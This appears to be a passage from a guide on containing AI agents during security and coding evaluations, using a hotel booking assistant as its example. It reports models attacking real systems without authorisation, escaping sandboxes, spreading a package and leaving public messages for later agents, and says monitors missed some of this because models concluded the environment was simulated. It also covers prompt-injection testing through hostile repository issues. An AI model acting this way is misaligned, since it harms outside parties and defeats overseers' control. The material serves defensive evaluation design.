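Instructions are a weak form of containment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's evaluation as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Anthropic had more success with Opus 4.7, which became much less likely to proceed when clues indicated that nobody had authorised the attack. Because an instruction that restrains one model may fail on the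 next, the network has to enforce the limit.

**Keys and accounts.** Each run should have its own decoy keys, so the team can trace a leaked key to the run that leaked it. A key that opens nothing is the safest kind, but with it the team can't see what a thief could have done next. To continue the attack, the team can make the key valid for a disposable account that holds only invented data. That account needs the same access rights as the real one.

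A useful permission letter names the accounts, the dates, the permitted attacks and a person who can stop the test. It should also record the network settings and who will check them. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access even though they were working together. A provider can consent to tests on its own systems but not on behalf of its other customers. If a provider refuses, the company has to test a copy or an imitation of the system instead.

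AISI learned of its incident on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Reading the model's reasoning might not have been enough to detect it. Anthropic found that its new offline monitors would have missed the Python package incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A network log would still have recorded the upload.

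Irregular points out that cyber evaluations are hard to monitor because even the permitted activity looks like an attack. Coding tests should be easier to monitor, because an assistant fixing a booking form has no reason to scan thousands of addresses or create email accounts.

A test run should end automatically if it contacts anything outside the test network. It can continue after a control blocks an action or an attack succeeds inside the network. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That delay may suit an expensive training run, but a test should stop sooner because Claude's package reached 15 systems in about an hour. The hotel company loses only one attempt by stopping at once.

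One of AISI's agents left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Leftovers like these can harm outsiders, and they also mean that the test attempts are no longer independent. The team should restore the machine from a clean copy, cancel the keys, remove any posts, and then check from an outside account that nothing remains visible.

AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left and notify the users they had contacted. Anthropic sent its notifications on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, and was still trying to reach one organisation when it published on 30 July. A list of contacts prepared before the test would shorten that delay. Waiting for complaints isn't enough, since the people affected may not know that anything happened.

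### Imitations, private copies and live tests

The hotel company has three ways to supply the services its assistant connects to.

| Approach | What is real | Faults it can miss | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full imitation | The assistant; a script or another model answers for every service | Flaws in server code, and the way a service shortens or filters text | Nobody outside, if the network is sealed |
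| Private copies | The assistant, the server software and the booking software, with invented data | Differences between the copy and the provider's current version | Nobody outside, if the network is sealed |
| Limited live test | The assistant and the provider's service, through test accounts | Attacks that the provider or the law doesn't permit | The provider, its users, and anyone who reads a public post |

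Full imitation is practical for developing attacks, but its results can be hard to interpret. Anthropic recreated the Python package incident in a simulated exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway, because models often gave invalid reasons for concluding that their targets weren't real. The hotel company should therefore count a harmful action in an imitation as a failure.

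Most of the test should run on private copies of the real systems. The company controls the booking software and the database server, so it can run copies of both with invented guest data. The other four services run on their providers' machines. The company may be able to install the same software itself for some of them, and it will need an imitation or a test account for the rest.

A limited live test can then answer the questions that depend on a provider. The company would repeat the attacks that worked on the copies, along with some that failed, since the real service might present the text more persuasively. For the error-report attack, a tester would submit the report as a guest would, using a test account. The repository where the assistant might send data should be public, belong to the test account, and hold nothing of value. A private repository would be safer, but the decision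 of auto mode's classifier depends partly on whether the destination is public, so using a private one could change the result. If the attack works, only an invented guest's details become public.

Strangers' assistants can also read a hostile issue on a public repository, so the live version should ask for something harmless, such as adding a marked word to a file, and the team should delete it soon after the test. This harmless version shows whether the assistant follows a stranger's instructions, but not whether it would refuse to steal a key. The team can test the key theft on a private copy of the repository and report the two results separately.

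### What laboratories and evaluators changed

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also checked recent internal evaluations and found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. External evaluations resumed under the new practices, which include first asking the model to attack its own sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access.

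OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and evaluations that use tools. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual review and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Anthropic has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

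Evaluators still disagree about whether to allow internet access during tests. Irregular argues that some tests need it because real attackers use the internet, and CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports the same argument. In August, AISI decided to make staff justify each grant of access. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* later reported that AISI would go further and run future evaluations offline. AISI (2026) wrote in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

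Irregular's argument is weaker for a coding assistant because the team knows in advance which packages, manuals and services an ordinary bug fix requires, and can copy most of them into the test network. The copies won't reveal faults in a provider's own service, but the team can look for those in a few supervised runs on test accounts, without giving the assistant access to the rest of the internet.
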